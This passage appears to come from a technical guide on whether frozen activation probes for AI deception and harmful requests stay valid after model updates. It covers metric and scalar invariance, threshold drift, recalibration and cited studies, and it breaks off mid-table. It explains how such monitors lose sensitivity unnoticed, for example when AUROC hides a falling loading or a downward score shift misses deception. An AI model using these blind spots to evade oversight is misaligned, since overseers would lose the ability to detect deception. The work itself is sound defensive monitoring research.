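Once a team has shown that a probe responds to the same kind of deception on both checkpoints, it can test whether the probe responds equally strongly. Metric invariance means that one more unit of deception raises the score by the same amount on each checkpoint. This amount is the probe's loading, w · v, where w is the probe's weight vector and v is the direction in which activations move as deception increases. Freezing the probe fixes w, so the loading changes only if post-training changes v.

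### Estimating the loading on each checkpoint

With labeled episodes from both checkpoints, a regression gives the answer directly. Let g be 0 for the old checkpoint and 1 for the new one, and fit

s = a + bη + cg + d(η × g) + ε

Here a and b are the intercept and loading on the old checkpoint, c is the change in the intercept, and d is the change in the loading. Metric invariance holds if d, called the interaction, is zero. When η is 0 for honest episodes and 1 for deceptive ones, d is the gap between the mean deceptive and honest scores on the new checkpoint minus the same gap on the old one. For the ten invented scores, the 60-degree rotation cut the gap from 3.5 to 1.75, so d is −1.75.

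The shortage of deceptive episodes limits what this test can detect. Suppose the team has 1,000 honest episodes from each checkpoint, 200 deceptive ones from the old and 20 from the new, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 within each class. The standard error of d is then about 0.34, and nearly all of it comes from the 20 new deceptive episodes. The test would easily detect a fall of 1.75. A 30-degree rotation would lower the loading by 0.47, which is only 1.4 standard errors, so the test would usually miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 140 deceptive episodes from the new checkpoint.

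With so few labels, a non-significant d is weak evidence that the loadings are equal. It's better to choose the largest acceptable change in advance, say 10% of the old loading, and accept metric invariance only if the whole confidence interval for d lies within that margin. The regression also has to use raw scores, because rescaling each checkpoint's scores to a standard deviation of 1 would make a change in the noise look like a change in the loading.

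Graded labels can show more than yes-or-no labels, such as whether a probe's score rises steadily with deception or only jumps for blatant lies. Some graded labels already exist. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes the deception scores that accompany four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets and puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. In two of the four, the scores rose with the stakes of the situation, so a probe that responds to high stakes would appear to have a loading on deception. A team using these scores should add the stakes to the regression as a rival property.

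*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) derives a score from behavior alone. The score is the probability that a model answers a complex question wrongly but a simpler, related question correctly in the same conversation. It applies to a type of question rather than a single episode, and the paper acknowledges that this inconsistency is not conclusive evidence of deception.

Errors in graded labels flatten the regression line, and can do so by different amounts on different checkpoints. The estimated loading is the true loading multiplied by the share of the labels' variance that reflects real differences in deception. Suppose the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. If real deception has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the old checkpoint, that share is 80%. If the new checkpoint's episodes are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 64%. The loading would seem to have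 fallen by a fifth even though the probe works as before. The team can avoid this by choosing episodes that cover the same range of deception on both checkpoints, or by grading some episodes twice to estimate the error.

### Comparing several probes at once

The factor model can test loadings without labels, but only their ratios. With six probes and one factor, the team first fits a model in which every loading is free on both checkpoints. They then fit a second model in which each probe's loading is the same on both, while the variance of deception may differ. The second model adds five constraints, not six, because without labels a uniform fall in the loadings cannot be distinguished from a fall in the variance of deception. If the second model fits clearly worse, some loadings have changed relative to the others.

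Rotations often change the ratios, since the probes point in different directions. Suppose two probes lie 30 degrees on either side of v, in the same plane, and post-training turns v 20 degrees toward one of them. That probe's loading rises by 14% and the other's falls by 26%.

To find out which loadings changed, the team has to fix the scale. Software often does this by setting one probe's loading to 1 on both checkpoints. If that probe's loading has halved while the other five stayed the same, those five will appear to have doubled. Repeating the analysis with each probe as the reference makes this mistake easier to spot.

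Researchers have run the equal-loadings test on language models, but with questionnaires rather than probes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item personality inventory as simulated people. When the models were given only demographic information about each person, every pair of models differed significantly in the loadings of 16 to 22 items, after a correction for multiple testing. The differences went in both directions. The models came from different developers, so they presumably differ more than two checkpoints of one model do.

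Some studies instead compare loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is the cosine between two lists of loadings. By convention, a value of 0.95 or more means the factors are identical. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, found that random factors could exceed 0.85 by chance on a 17-item, three-factor questionnaire. A more basic problem is that the coefficient can stay high when loadings change, which makes it a poor test of metric invariance. If three probes have loadings of 2, 3 and 4, the coefficient is still 0.98 after the first loading halves, and it is 1 if all three halve.

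### What a rotation costs

AUROC can also hide a change in the loading. Suppose honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and with means d′σ apart. Draw one score from each class and subtract the honest one from the deceptive one. The difference follows a bell curve with mean d′σ. Its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive, which gives

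AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Suppose a probe points along v, with a noise of 1 and a class separation of 3. If v rotates by an angle θ and keeps its length, the separation along the probe becomes 3 cos θ. The last column of the table assumes a threshold that flags 1% of honest episodes, whose scores do not change.

| Rotation of v | Separation | AUROC | Deceptive episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
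| 15° | 2.90 | 0.980 | 72% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 | 61% |
| 45° | 2.12 | 0.933 | 42% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 | 20% |

A 30-degree rotation lowers the loading by 13% but the AUROC by less than 0.02. AUROC hardly responds to changes in separation (d′) when it is near its ceiling. Lowering d′ by 0.1 reduces AUROC by about 0.003 when d′ is 3 and by about 0.02 when d′ is 1. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different families. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, but only 65–79% of their d′.

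The angle alone doesn't determine the loading, because v can also change in length. Suppose training adds a component u to v at right angles to w. Then w · (v + u) = w · v, since w · u is zero. If v has length 3 and u has length 1.73, the new direction is 30 degrees from the old one, but the loading is still 3, so the probe can't detect the rotation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction v could move in is nearly perpendicular to w, so large rotations can have small effects on the loading.

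For this reason, a study of truth or deception directions should measure both angle and length, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) does for truth directions before and after context is added to a statement. The angle alone can still indicate a large drop in loading. Sturgeon and colleagues tested an already released misaligned model whose truth direction had a cosine of only 0.35 with the original model's. If the length stayed constant, this would reduce a loading of 3 to about 1.

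### Eight successors of four base models

The most detailed test of a frozen probe under rotation concerns harmful requests, not deception. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. He then used each probe to score the same prompts on two models derived from its base model: the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples from its larger model R1.

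The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, it pairs a safe request about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos grouped the prompts by type and tested each probe on a type left out of its training data. The probes used activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and Tsatsos left out the chat template so that every model received the same tokens.

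Tsatsos measured rotation using the difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts in each model. The table compares this rotation with the frozen probe's performance. "Separation kept" is the frozen probe's d′ on the successor divided by the d′ of a probe fitted to that successor. If the activations for the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, and rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss, this ratio would be cos θ.

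| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC on base | AUROC on successor | Separation kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 35° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 31° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 34° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 91% | 83% |
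| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 99% | 96% |

The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation between the two. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In all eight cases, probes fitted to the successors scored higher than the original probes did on the base models, which may explain why some frozen probes improved.

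On all four distilled models, the frozen probe kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than the angle predicts. This would happen if part of the rotation were perpendicular to the probe's weights. However, the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for each model's share extends 11 to 19 points in each direction, the test across the four models (p = 0.035) uses only four numbers, and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent difference.

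Tsatsos also checked whether the rotation was specific to safety. The 38 control directions came from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it is longer than the median, or which arbitrary half of the prompt types it belongs to. Under distillation, the directions for the arbitrary halves rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the one for length rotated more. A rotation of about 30 degrees therefore seems to be an ordinary effect of this kind of training. A team that measures how far its deception direction has rotated should measure some unrelated directions too.

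The probes detected more than vocabulary, at least on XSTest, where they beat the best text-only classifier (AUROC 0.728) by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench they led by 0.03 to 0.20 and flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests at their default threshold. The probes that transferred so well were probably responding in part to how dangerous a request sounds.

### Why a stable ranking doesn't imply an equal loading

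AUROC and the share of separation kept do not depend on the units of the score. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROCs correspond to a d′ of 1.88 before distillation and 1.79 afterward, a fall of 5%. But d′ is the loading divided by the noise, so it would fall by the same 5% whether both had roughly doubled or roughly halved. Tsatsos's results show that frozen probes can still rank prompts correctly after heavy training, but not whether one step from safe to unsafe still adds the same amount to the score.

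There is indirect evidence that scores often don't rise with deception at the same rate across fine-tuned versions of a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes for harmful requests across 16 public model updates. At the layers where the probes worked best, no update changed the AUROC by more than 0.0058. Shire and Kim then tested how well simple changes in harmless prompts' scores explained each probe's new false-alarm rate. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, a shift in the mean alone came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73% of cases, and a shift plus a change in spread did so in 90.5%. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved, the shift alone came that close in 9, and the shift plus the change in spread did so in 17.

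The spread of the scores had therefore changed in many cases. If d′ stays the same while the spread grows by a fifth, the gap between the class means must also have grown by a fifth, so the loading has changed. This inference assumes that the spread of the harmful scores grew as much as that of the harmless ones, and comparing the gaps directly would be a better test. Still, it suggests that metric invariance can fail in updates that leave AUROC almost unchanged.

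Fine-tuning also worsened probes' rankings in other studies. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two small instruction-tuned models and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of probe, layer and update. It fell that much in 54% of combinations with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model with compressed weights, but compression alone caused such drops in only 1–3% of cases. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after the model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests.

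In Duan's tests, how often probes degraded depended heavily on the property they measured. Across all the updates, probes that detect personal information showed a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from similar safe ones. In one set of experiments, the personal-information probes fell from a typical AUROC of 0.855 to about 0.72. By the formula above, that cuts d′ from 1.5 to about 0.8, roughly the effect of a 55 to 60 degree rotation. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan checked, so the activations still contained the information. This pattern is typical of a metric failure, in which the construct is still readable but the old probe responds to it more weakly relative to the noise.

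Several differences in design could explain why Duan found much more damage than Tsatsos or Shire and Kim. Duan tested six fixed layers rather than the best one, and Shire and Kim also saw larger losses, of up to 0.11, at other layers. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, and Laubrock found that post-training changed probe directions far more at that position than over the text itself. Duan's fine-tuning was also narrower, and some of it targeted the behavior that a probe measured. In Duan's 12 comparisons, probes on the model's responses lost more than probes on its prompts (0.082 against 0.030), which is worrying because deception probes usually read responses.

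Direct evidence on deception is scarce. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports close agreement between original and retrained detectors, but the original detector was never run on the activations that preference training had changed, so the agreement does not test whether the loading changed.

The loading may also change for only one kind of deception. If post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports, a general probe could respond as strongly as before to invented facts but much less to flattery. A regression over all episodes would average the two responses, so the team should estimate a separate d for each type with enough labels.

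### Which probes keep their loadings

The fitting method affects how much a probe's loading depends on fragile features of the activations. A mean-difference probe uses the difference between the class means as its weights. A discriminant probe also divides by the variance within each class, which gives extra weight to directions where the activations vary little. Logistic regression behaves similarly unless strong regularization keeps its weights small.

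Two invented directions illustrate the trade-off. In the first, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 2. In the second, the means are 0.5 apart and the standard deviation is 0.25. Suppose an update removes the gap between the means in the second direction.

| Probe | Weights | Loading before | Loading after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 2 and 0.5 | 4.25 | 4 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
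| Discriminant | 0.5 and 8 | 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The discriminant probe is twice as good on the old checkpoint because it uses the small but reliable difference in the second direction. When that difference disappears, the discriminant probe loses 80% of its loading, while the mean-difference probe loses 6%.

Alpman and Altun found this pattern in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, where they transferred probes between different models using a rotation fitted on neutral text. The table gives AUROCs for 12 pairs of models. They used logistic probes and tuned the regularization on the source model.

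| Task | Mean-difference, carried | Logistic, carried |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and harmful conversations (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Safe and unsafe requests (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When transferred to another model, the mean-difference probes kept between 86% and 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of mean-difference probes fitted on that model. High-variance directions corresponded better between models than low-variance ones, which fits the explanation above. Probes that relied on low-variance directions were also unstable within a single model, where two probes fitted on separate halves of the data pointed in very different directions.

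However, on one test of prompt injection, in which malicious text is inserted to override a model's instructions, the carried logistic probes did better (0.84 against 0.78). Both kinds of probe lost accuracy on sycophancy, the only task that depended on the model's own behavior. The logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, a drop more than twice as large as that of the mean-difference probes. Deception is closer to sycophancy than to the other tasks because it also depends on the model's own behavior.

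More stable probes can also be less accurate on the original model. Within a model, Sadeghi and Becker's best discriminant probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while their mean-difference probes had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Transfer between unrelated models is harder than transfer across an update, because the fitted rotation adds its own errors. Tsatsos tested mean-difference probes at every layer of the distilled and instruction-tuned successor checkpoints. The largest loss was 0.03, but Tsatsos did not compare them with logistic probes layer by layer. A cautious team could include both logistic and mean-difference probes in its battery. If the logistic probes' loadings fall and the mean-difference probes' do not, the update has probably disturbed low-variance directions.

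### Correlations and graded answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) came close to estimating loadings on two checkpoints in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, because their outcomes were numbers rather than classes. They asked questions that models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ in a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. For three base models, they fitted probes to predict each model's own answers from a neutral sentence about each country or occupation. They then applied the probes unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions and compared the predictions with answers obtained through jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals).

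For many questions about countries and occupations, the frozen probes did about as well as probes fitted to the instruction-tuned models. They often did much worse for political figures and made-up names, though many of these answers were hard to predict even with the fitted probes. The instruction-tuned models may also have answered differently from the base models, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the representation changed.

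Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by Pearson correlation, which has the same limitation as AUROC. If every prediction on the new checkpoint were half as far from the average, the slope would halve but the correlation would stay the same. Regressing the predictions on the answers separately for each checkpoint would have given both loadings from the same data.

### When the loadings differ

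When metric invariance fails, a plot of score against deception has lines with different slopes for the two checkpoints. The lines may cross, so that the new checkpoint scores higher than the old one on mild deception but lower on serious deception.

When metric invariance fails, a team can't compare differences in score between checkpoints. Suppose the loading is 3.5 on the old checkpoint and 1.75 on the new one, and a team tests whether a reminder to be honest reduces deception. The reminder lowers the mean score by 0.7 on the old checkpoint and 0.5 on the new one, so it seems to have become less effective. Dividing by the loadings gives reductions of 0.20 and 0.29 units of deception, so it has become more effective. The same error can occur when a team compares checkpoints by the gap in scores between coding and customer-service traffic, or between the beginning and end of a conversation.

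The team can still rank episodes within the new checkpoint if d′ is high enough. It can also compare score gaps across checkpoints by dividing each gap by its checkpoint's loading, if it has enough labels to estimate both loadings. If only some probes in the battery have changed, a case psychometricians call partial metric invariance, it can base the comparison on the others. With few labels, though, the uncertainty in the new loading carries over to every converted score. In the earlier example with 20 deceptive episodes, the standard error was about 10% of the loading, not counting errors in the labels.

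Equal loadings allow a team to compare changes in score, but not the scores themselves. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have also shown that the intercepts are equal. If post-training adds 0.4 to every score, the slopes and the differences between scores don't change, but an honest episode that used to score just below the threshold is now flagged as deceptive.

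## Scalar invariance: whether one alarm threshold still works

A fixed alarm threshold means the same thing on two checkpoints only if equally deceptive episodes get the same scores on both. Scalar invariance requires equal loadings and equal intercepts, so equally deceptive episodes get the same score on average. Alarm rates can still differ, because they also depend on how widely scores scatter around that average.

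If post-training adds the same vector to every activation, all of a frozen probe's scores shift by the same amount. AUROC doesn't change because the scores keep the same ranking. But the alarm threshold stays fixed, so an upward shift pushes more scores over it.

The table shows how much this matters if honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart (d′ = 3). The threshold is 2.33 above the honest mean, so it flags 1% of honest episodes.

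| Change after the update | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Deceptive episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Spread grows by 20% | 0.961 | 2.6% | 71% |
| Spread shrinks by 20% | 0.996 | 0.2% | 80% |

A shift in the probe's scores moves the false-alarm rate and the detection rate in the same direction. If scores shift upward, reviewers get so many alarms that somebody will notice. A downward shift is more dangerous because the probe misses more deception while the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement.

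The last two rows change the error variance but not the means. The false-alarm rate alone can't distinguish a wider spread from an upward shift, since a shift of 0.39 would also produce a rate of 2.6%. The median honest score can distinguish them, because it rises with an upward shift but doesn't change when only the spread does.

An upward shift in probe scores multiplies the false-alarm rate by more when the threshold is stricter. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies the rate by 2.5 if it was originally 5%, by 3.4 if it was 1%, and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%.

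### One threshold across model updates

Nobody appears to have published a test of a frozen deception threshold across checkpoints, so the evidence comes from probes for harmful requests. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the older model, then ran the same prompts through the newer one. The false-alarm rate rose most between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B v0.1, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. If the benign prompts' scores followed a bell curve and only their mean had moved, it would have moved by about 1.3 standard deviations.

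The next update of the same model, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, had the opposite effect. The false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Shire and Kim also applied Duan's AUROC-based criteria for a stale probe to all 18 of their main combinations of update and dataset, and the criteria flagged none.

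In nine of those combinations, the older checkpoint was a base model and the newer one was usually its instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. In the other nine, where most of the models had already had some post-training, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The later training stages of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, from supervised fine-tuning through preference optimization to the final release, changed the rate by at most 22%. Thresholds may therefore hold up better after small post-training steps than after the jump from a base model. But Shire and Kim used raw prompts in the first group and mostly chat templates in the second, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

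Tsatsos also found threshold drift in his distilled models. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled versions, although AUROC hardly fell.

### Different text on the same model

These comparisons changed the model and kept the prompts fixed, but a threshold can fail just as badly when only the prompts change. On Tsatsos's base models, a threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts scored lower. A team could easily mistake this dataset shift for the effect of an update.

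Alpman and Altun set thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on other benign text, then applied them to XSTest's safe prompts. The rate rose to 27% for a model's own probes and 31% for probes transferred from another model. Comparing the two roughly, most of the increase came from the change of text rather than the change of model.

Curated benign prompts poorly predict the false-alarm rate on real users' prompts, for the same reason. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, with thresholds set to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Each threshold was set using only 200 prompts, but that would normally shift the rate by a percentage point or two, far too little to explain the increase. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user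 prompts carried over better to another.

A release often changes both the model and its traffic. For example, a checkpoint that is better at programming may attract more programmers. To separate the effects, a team can run old and new prompts through both checkpoints. Suppose the old checkpoint's false-alarm rate is 1% on the old prompts and 3% on the new ones, while the new checkpoint's rates are 2% and 6%. The new traffic tripled the rate and the update doubled it. A team that compared only the 1% with the 6% would attribute the whole sixfold increase to the update.

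### Offsets unrelated to deception

Chat templates are an obvious possible cause of shifted scores, given the constant offset that Sturgeon and colleagues found in their truth probes' scores. In three of Shire and Kim's updates, the text wrapped around the user's message changed along with the weights. One release added a default system message, another reworded it, and the third switched from raw text to a chat template. After these updates, the frozen probes flagged 2.4 to 10.4 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the wrapping from that of the weights.

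The offset also depends on which tokens the probe reads. After the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, false alarms more than doubled for a probe that averaged over the user's message, but fell by at least half for a probe at the last position of the prompt. The update therefore made the first probe too sensitive and the second not sensitive enough. Position may not be the only cause, because Shire and Kim reselected the layer and regularization for the second probe.

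Deception probes usually read the model's responses, so response length can affect their scores. Suppose the first 20 tokens of any response score 2 points higher than the rest. They raise the average score of a 100-token response by 0.4 but that of a 400-token response by only 0.1. If a new checkpoint writes 400 tokens where the old one wrote 100, its average score falls by 0.3 even if it is just as honest. Longer responses also average out more of the token-level noise, which narrows the spread of scores. If a probe takes the highest token score instead of the average, longer responses tend to score higher. The maximum of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the maximum of 1,000 about 3.2.

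Style is harder to control for. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, an essay on deception probes, notes that variants of a model may differ in the length, style and language of their outputs. It argues that this makes it hard to establish what scores honest models should get, especially when the variants come from different training methods, such as narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

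Surface changes can also shift the tails of a score distribution without shifting its middle. *Latent Undertow* (2026) added ordinary typos to prompts to test probes for malicious requests in Llama-3.1-8B. For a linear probe that read a single position, the median score did not change, but one malicious prompt in twenty lost at least 0.49. The corresponding loss was 0.022 for a linear probe that averaged over tokens. Alarms depend on the tails, so a team that checked only average scores would underestimate such a change.

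The subject of the fine-tuning data also affects the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the layer where it was worst, the false-alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after general training and 21 times after safety training. At the probe's chosen layer, the mean activation of benign prompts moved 29 units after general training and 51 after safety training. The component of that movement along the probe's weights was about 0.04 after general training and 2.1 after safety training.

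The offset was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so a brief fine-tune can't be assumed harmless. Each condition was a single training run. Honesty training could cause some of the largest offsets if it affects deception probes the way safety training affected these probes, but this is untested.

Hardware is easier to rule out as a cause. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor, the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. Configuration changes are a more plausible cause, since the Mistral update that halved detection also changed how the model encodes word positions and removed a limit on how far back it could attend.

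### Testing the intercepts

The test compares a frozen probe's scores on episodes that are equally deceptive on both checkpoints. The easiest of these anchors to find are episodes in which both checkpoints are honest. Both sets of episodes should use the same template and have a similar mix of tasks and response lengths, unless the team wants the comparison to include the effects of those differences.

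When all the episodes are honest, the change in the intercept is the difference between the two checkpoints' mean scores. If the loadings differ, the gap between their scores depends on how deceptive an episode is, so the team should report the gap separately for honest and deceptive episodes.

A shift of 0.4 means little on its own, so the team should express it as a false-alarm rate. Let k be the shift divided by the standard deviation of honest scores on the old checkpoint, and let r be the new standard deviation divided by the old one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that used to flag 1% now flags

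1 − Φ((2.33 − k)/r)

With a shift of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, as in the ten invented scores, k is 0.28. If the spread has not changed, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.1%.

The team can use the same formula to choose a margin for k in advance. If k stays between −0.15 and 0.15, the false-alarm rate stays below 1.5%, and the detection rate is at least about 70% when d′ is 3. With 1,000 honest episodes from each checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval for k is about ±0.09, which is narrow enough to confirm that a small shift lies within this margin.

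The factor model tests all the probes' intercepts together. With six probes, the team forces each probe's intercept to be equal across the two checkpoints but lets the average level of deception differ. This adds five constraints, but an intercept shift proportional to the loadings still looks the same as more deception. On anchor episodes, the team can also force the average level of deception to be equal. This sixth constraint makes such a shift detectable, provided the anchors are equally deceptive on both checkpoints.

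Because real scores have uneven tails, the team should also count how many honest episodes exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim compared several such checks in 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, looking for cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check after the update | Changed cases flagged | Unchanged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the drop in AUROC | 2% | 100% |
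| Estimate from the mean and spread of benign scores | 92% | 90% |
| Count of benign prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of benign scores | 97% | 54% |

The second and third checks need only stored benign prompts and access to the new model. The last check flags too many harmless changes to be useful alone.

### When only some probes keep their intercepts

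An update may shift some probes' intercepts and leave others unchanged, which psychometricians call partial scalar invariance. The unaffected probes can still show whether average deception has changed. The others need to be corrected or left out of the comparison.

Probes A, B and C again have loadings of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. On honest anchors, A and B score the same for both checkpoints, while C scores 0.4 higher on the new one. On ordinary traffic, the three mean scores have risen by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Dividing the first two increases by their loadings gives a rise in deception of 0.2 units. C gives the same result if its 0.4 offset is subtracted before dividing, but 0.47 if it isn't. A least-squares estimate that treated all three intercepts as unchanged would give 0.37, nearly twice the true rise. The thresholds for A and B can stay the same if the spread of their scores hasn't changed, while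 C's should rise by 0.4.

Shire and Kim's results suggest this pattern could be common among probes at different layers. On an average split of their data, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 103 of the 156 combinations. The rate changed this much at only about 3 of the 15 layers tested when Qwen2.5-7B became Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but at about 17 of 22 for Gemma-2-9B. Using a more flexible probe did not help much. At the best layers, false alarms at least doubled in seven of nine cases with a small neural network, compared with eight with the linear probe.

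The team needs anchors to tell which intercepts have moved. It can't rely on agreement among most of the probes, because one change in the activations can shift several intercepts at once. With enough probes, a few will seem to have shifted by chance, so the team should use half of the anchors to identify the affected probes and the other half to confirm the result.

### Resetting the threshold

If an intercept has moved, the simplest remedy is to recalibrate the threshold. The team runs honest episodes through the new checkpoint, scores them with the frozen probe, and moves the threshold to the score that only 1% of them reach. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 benign prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine combinations that started from a base model.

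The result is less exact for any single threshold. With 1,000 honest episodes, a 1% threshold is set by the ten highest scores, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Alpman and Altun calibrated on 125 prompts at a target of 5%, and in about one split in twenty the false-alarm rate on the remaining prompts was above 10%. Tied scores can also make some false-alarm rates impossible to reach. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) recalibrates a classifier at every release, using 59,706 benign samples. Of these, 24 shared the highest score, so no threshold could produce a false-alarm rate between zero and 0.04%.

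Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate, but it can't show whether the detector still catches deception. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is reset to a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector catches Φ(d′ − 2.33) of deceptive episodes. After a pure shift, d′ is still 3 and detection returns to 75%. If the spread has grown by 20%, d′ is 2.5 and detection falls to 57%. If the loading has dropped to zero, the detector flags 1% of deceptive episodes and 1% of honest ones, so its false-alarm rate is still on target.

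The old threshold can also make detection look better than it is. In the Mistral update with 15% false alarms, detection appeared to rise from 40% to 79% of harmful prompts. After Shire and Kim reset the threshold to give 1% false alarms, detection was 35%, slightly lower than before the update.

With thresholds set on XSTest's own safe prompts to give about 5% false alarms, Alpman and Altun's probes still differed just as widely in how many unsafe requests they caught. Mean-difference probes fitted on the model itself caught 86%, and those transferred from another model caught nearly as many, but transferred logistic probes caught only 51%. A logistic version of the method from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* caught 6%. The transferred probes came from other models, not earlier checkpoints, but after an update the false-alarm rate would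 be just as uninformative about how many deceptive episodes the recalibrated detector catches. Measuring that requires labeled deceptive episodes.

The honest episodes also need to resemble the traffic the detector will monitor, so the team should set the threshold on responses the new checkpoint wrote, not on old transcripts. However, those responses may not be honest.

Unlabeled traffic can serve as a substitute, since nearly all of it should be honest, but the threshold then depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Shire and Kim tested a version of this by keeping the threshold at the same percentile of all traffic scores. It worked well when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, detection fell to between 20% and 32%, because the extra harmful prompts raised the threshold.

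With deception, the update itself can cause this problem. Suppose 2% of a new checkpoint's responses are deceptive, d′ is 3, and the team sets the threshold to flag 1% of all responses, believing they are all honest. The high-scoring deceptive responses push the threshold up from 2.33 to about 3.1 standard deviations above the honest mean. The detector then catches about 45% of the deceptive responses instead of 75%, even though it still flags 1% of all responses, as the team intended.

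## Differential item functioning: which scenarios the probe scores differently

Resetting the threshold can bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 1% even though some kinds of honest episode now trigger far more alarms than before. Suppose four scenario types each make up a quarter of the honest traffic:

| Scenario type | False alarms, old checkpoint | False alarms, new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
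| Coding sessions | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Customer service | 1.0% | 0.8% |
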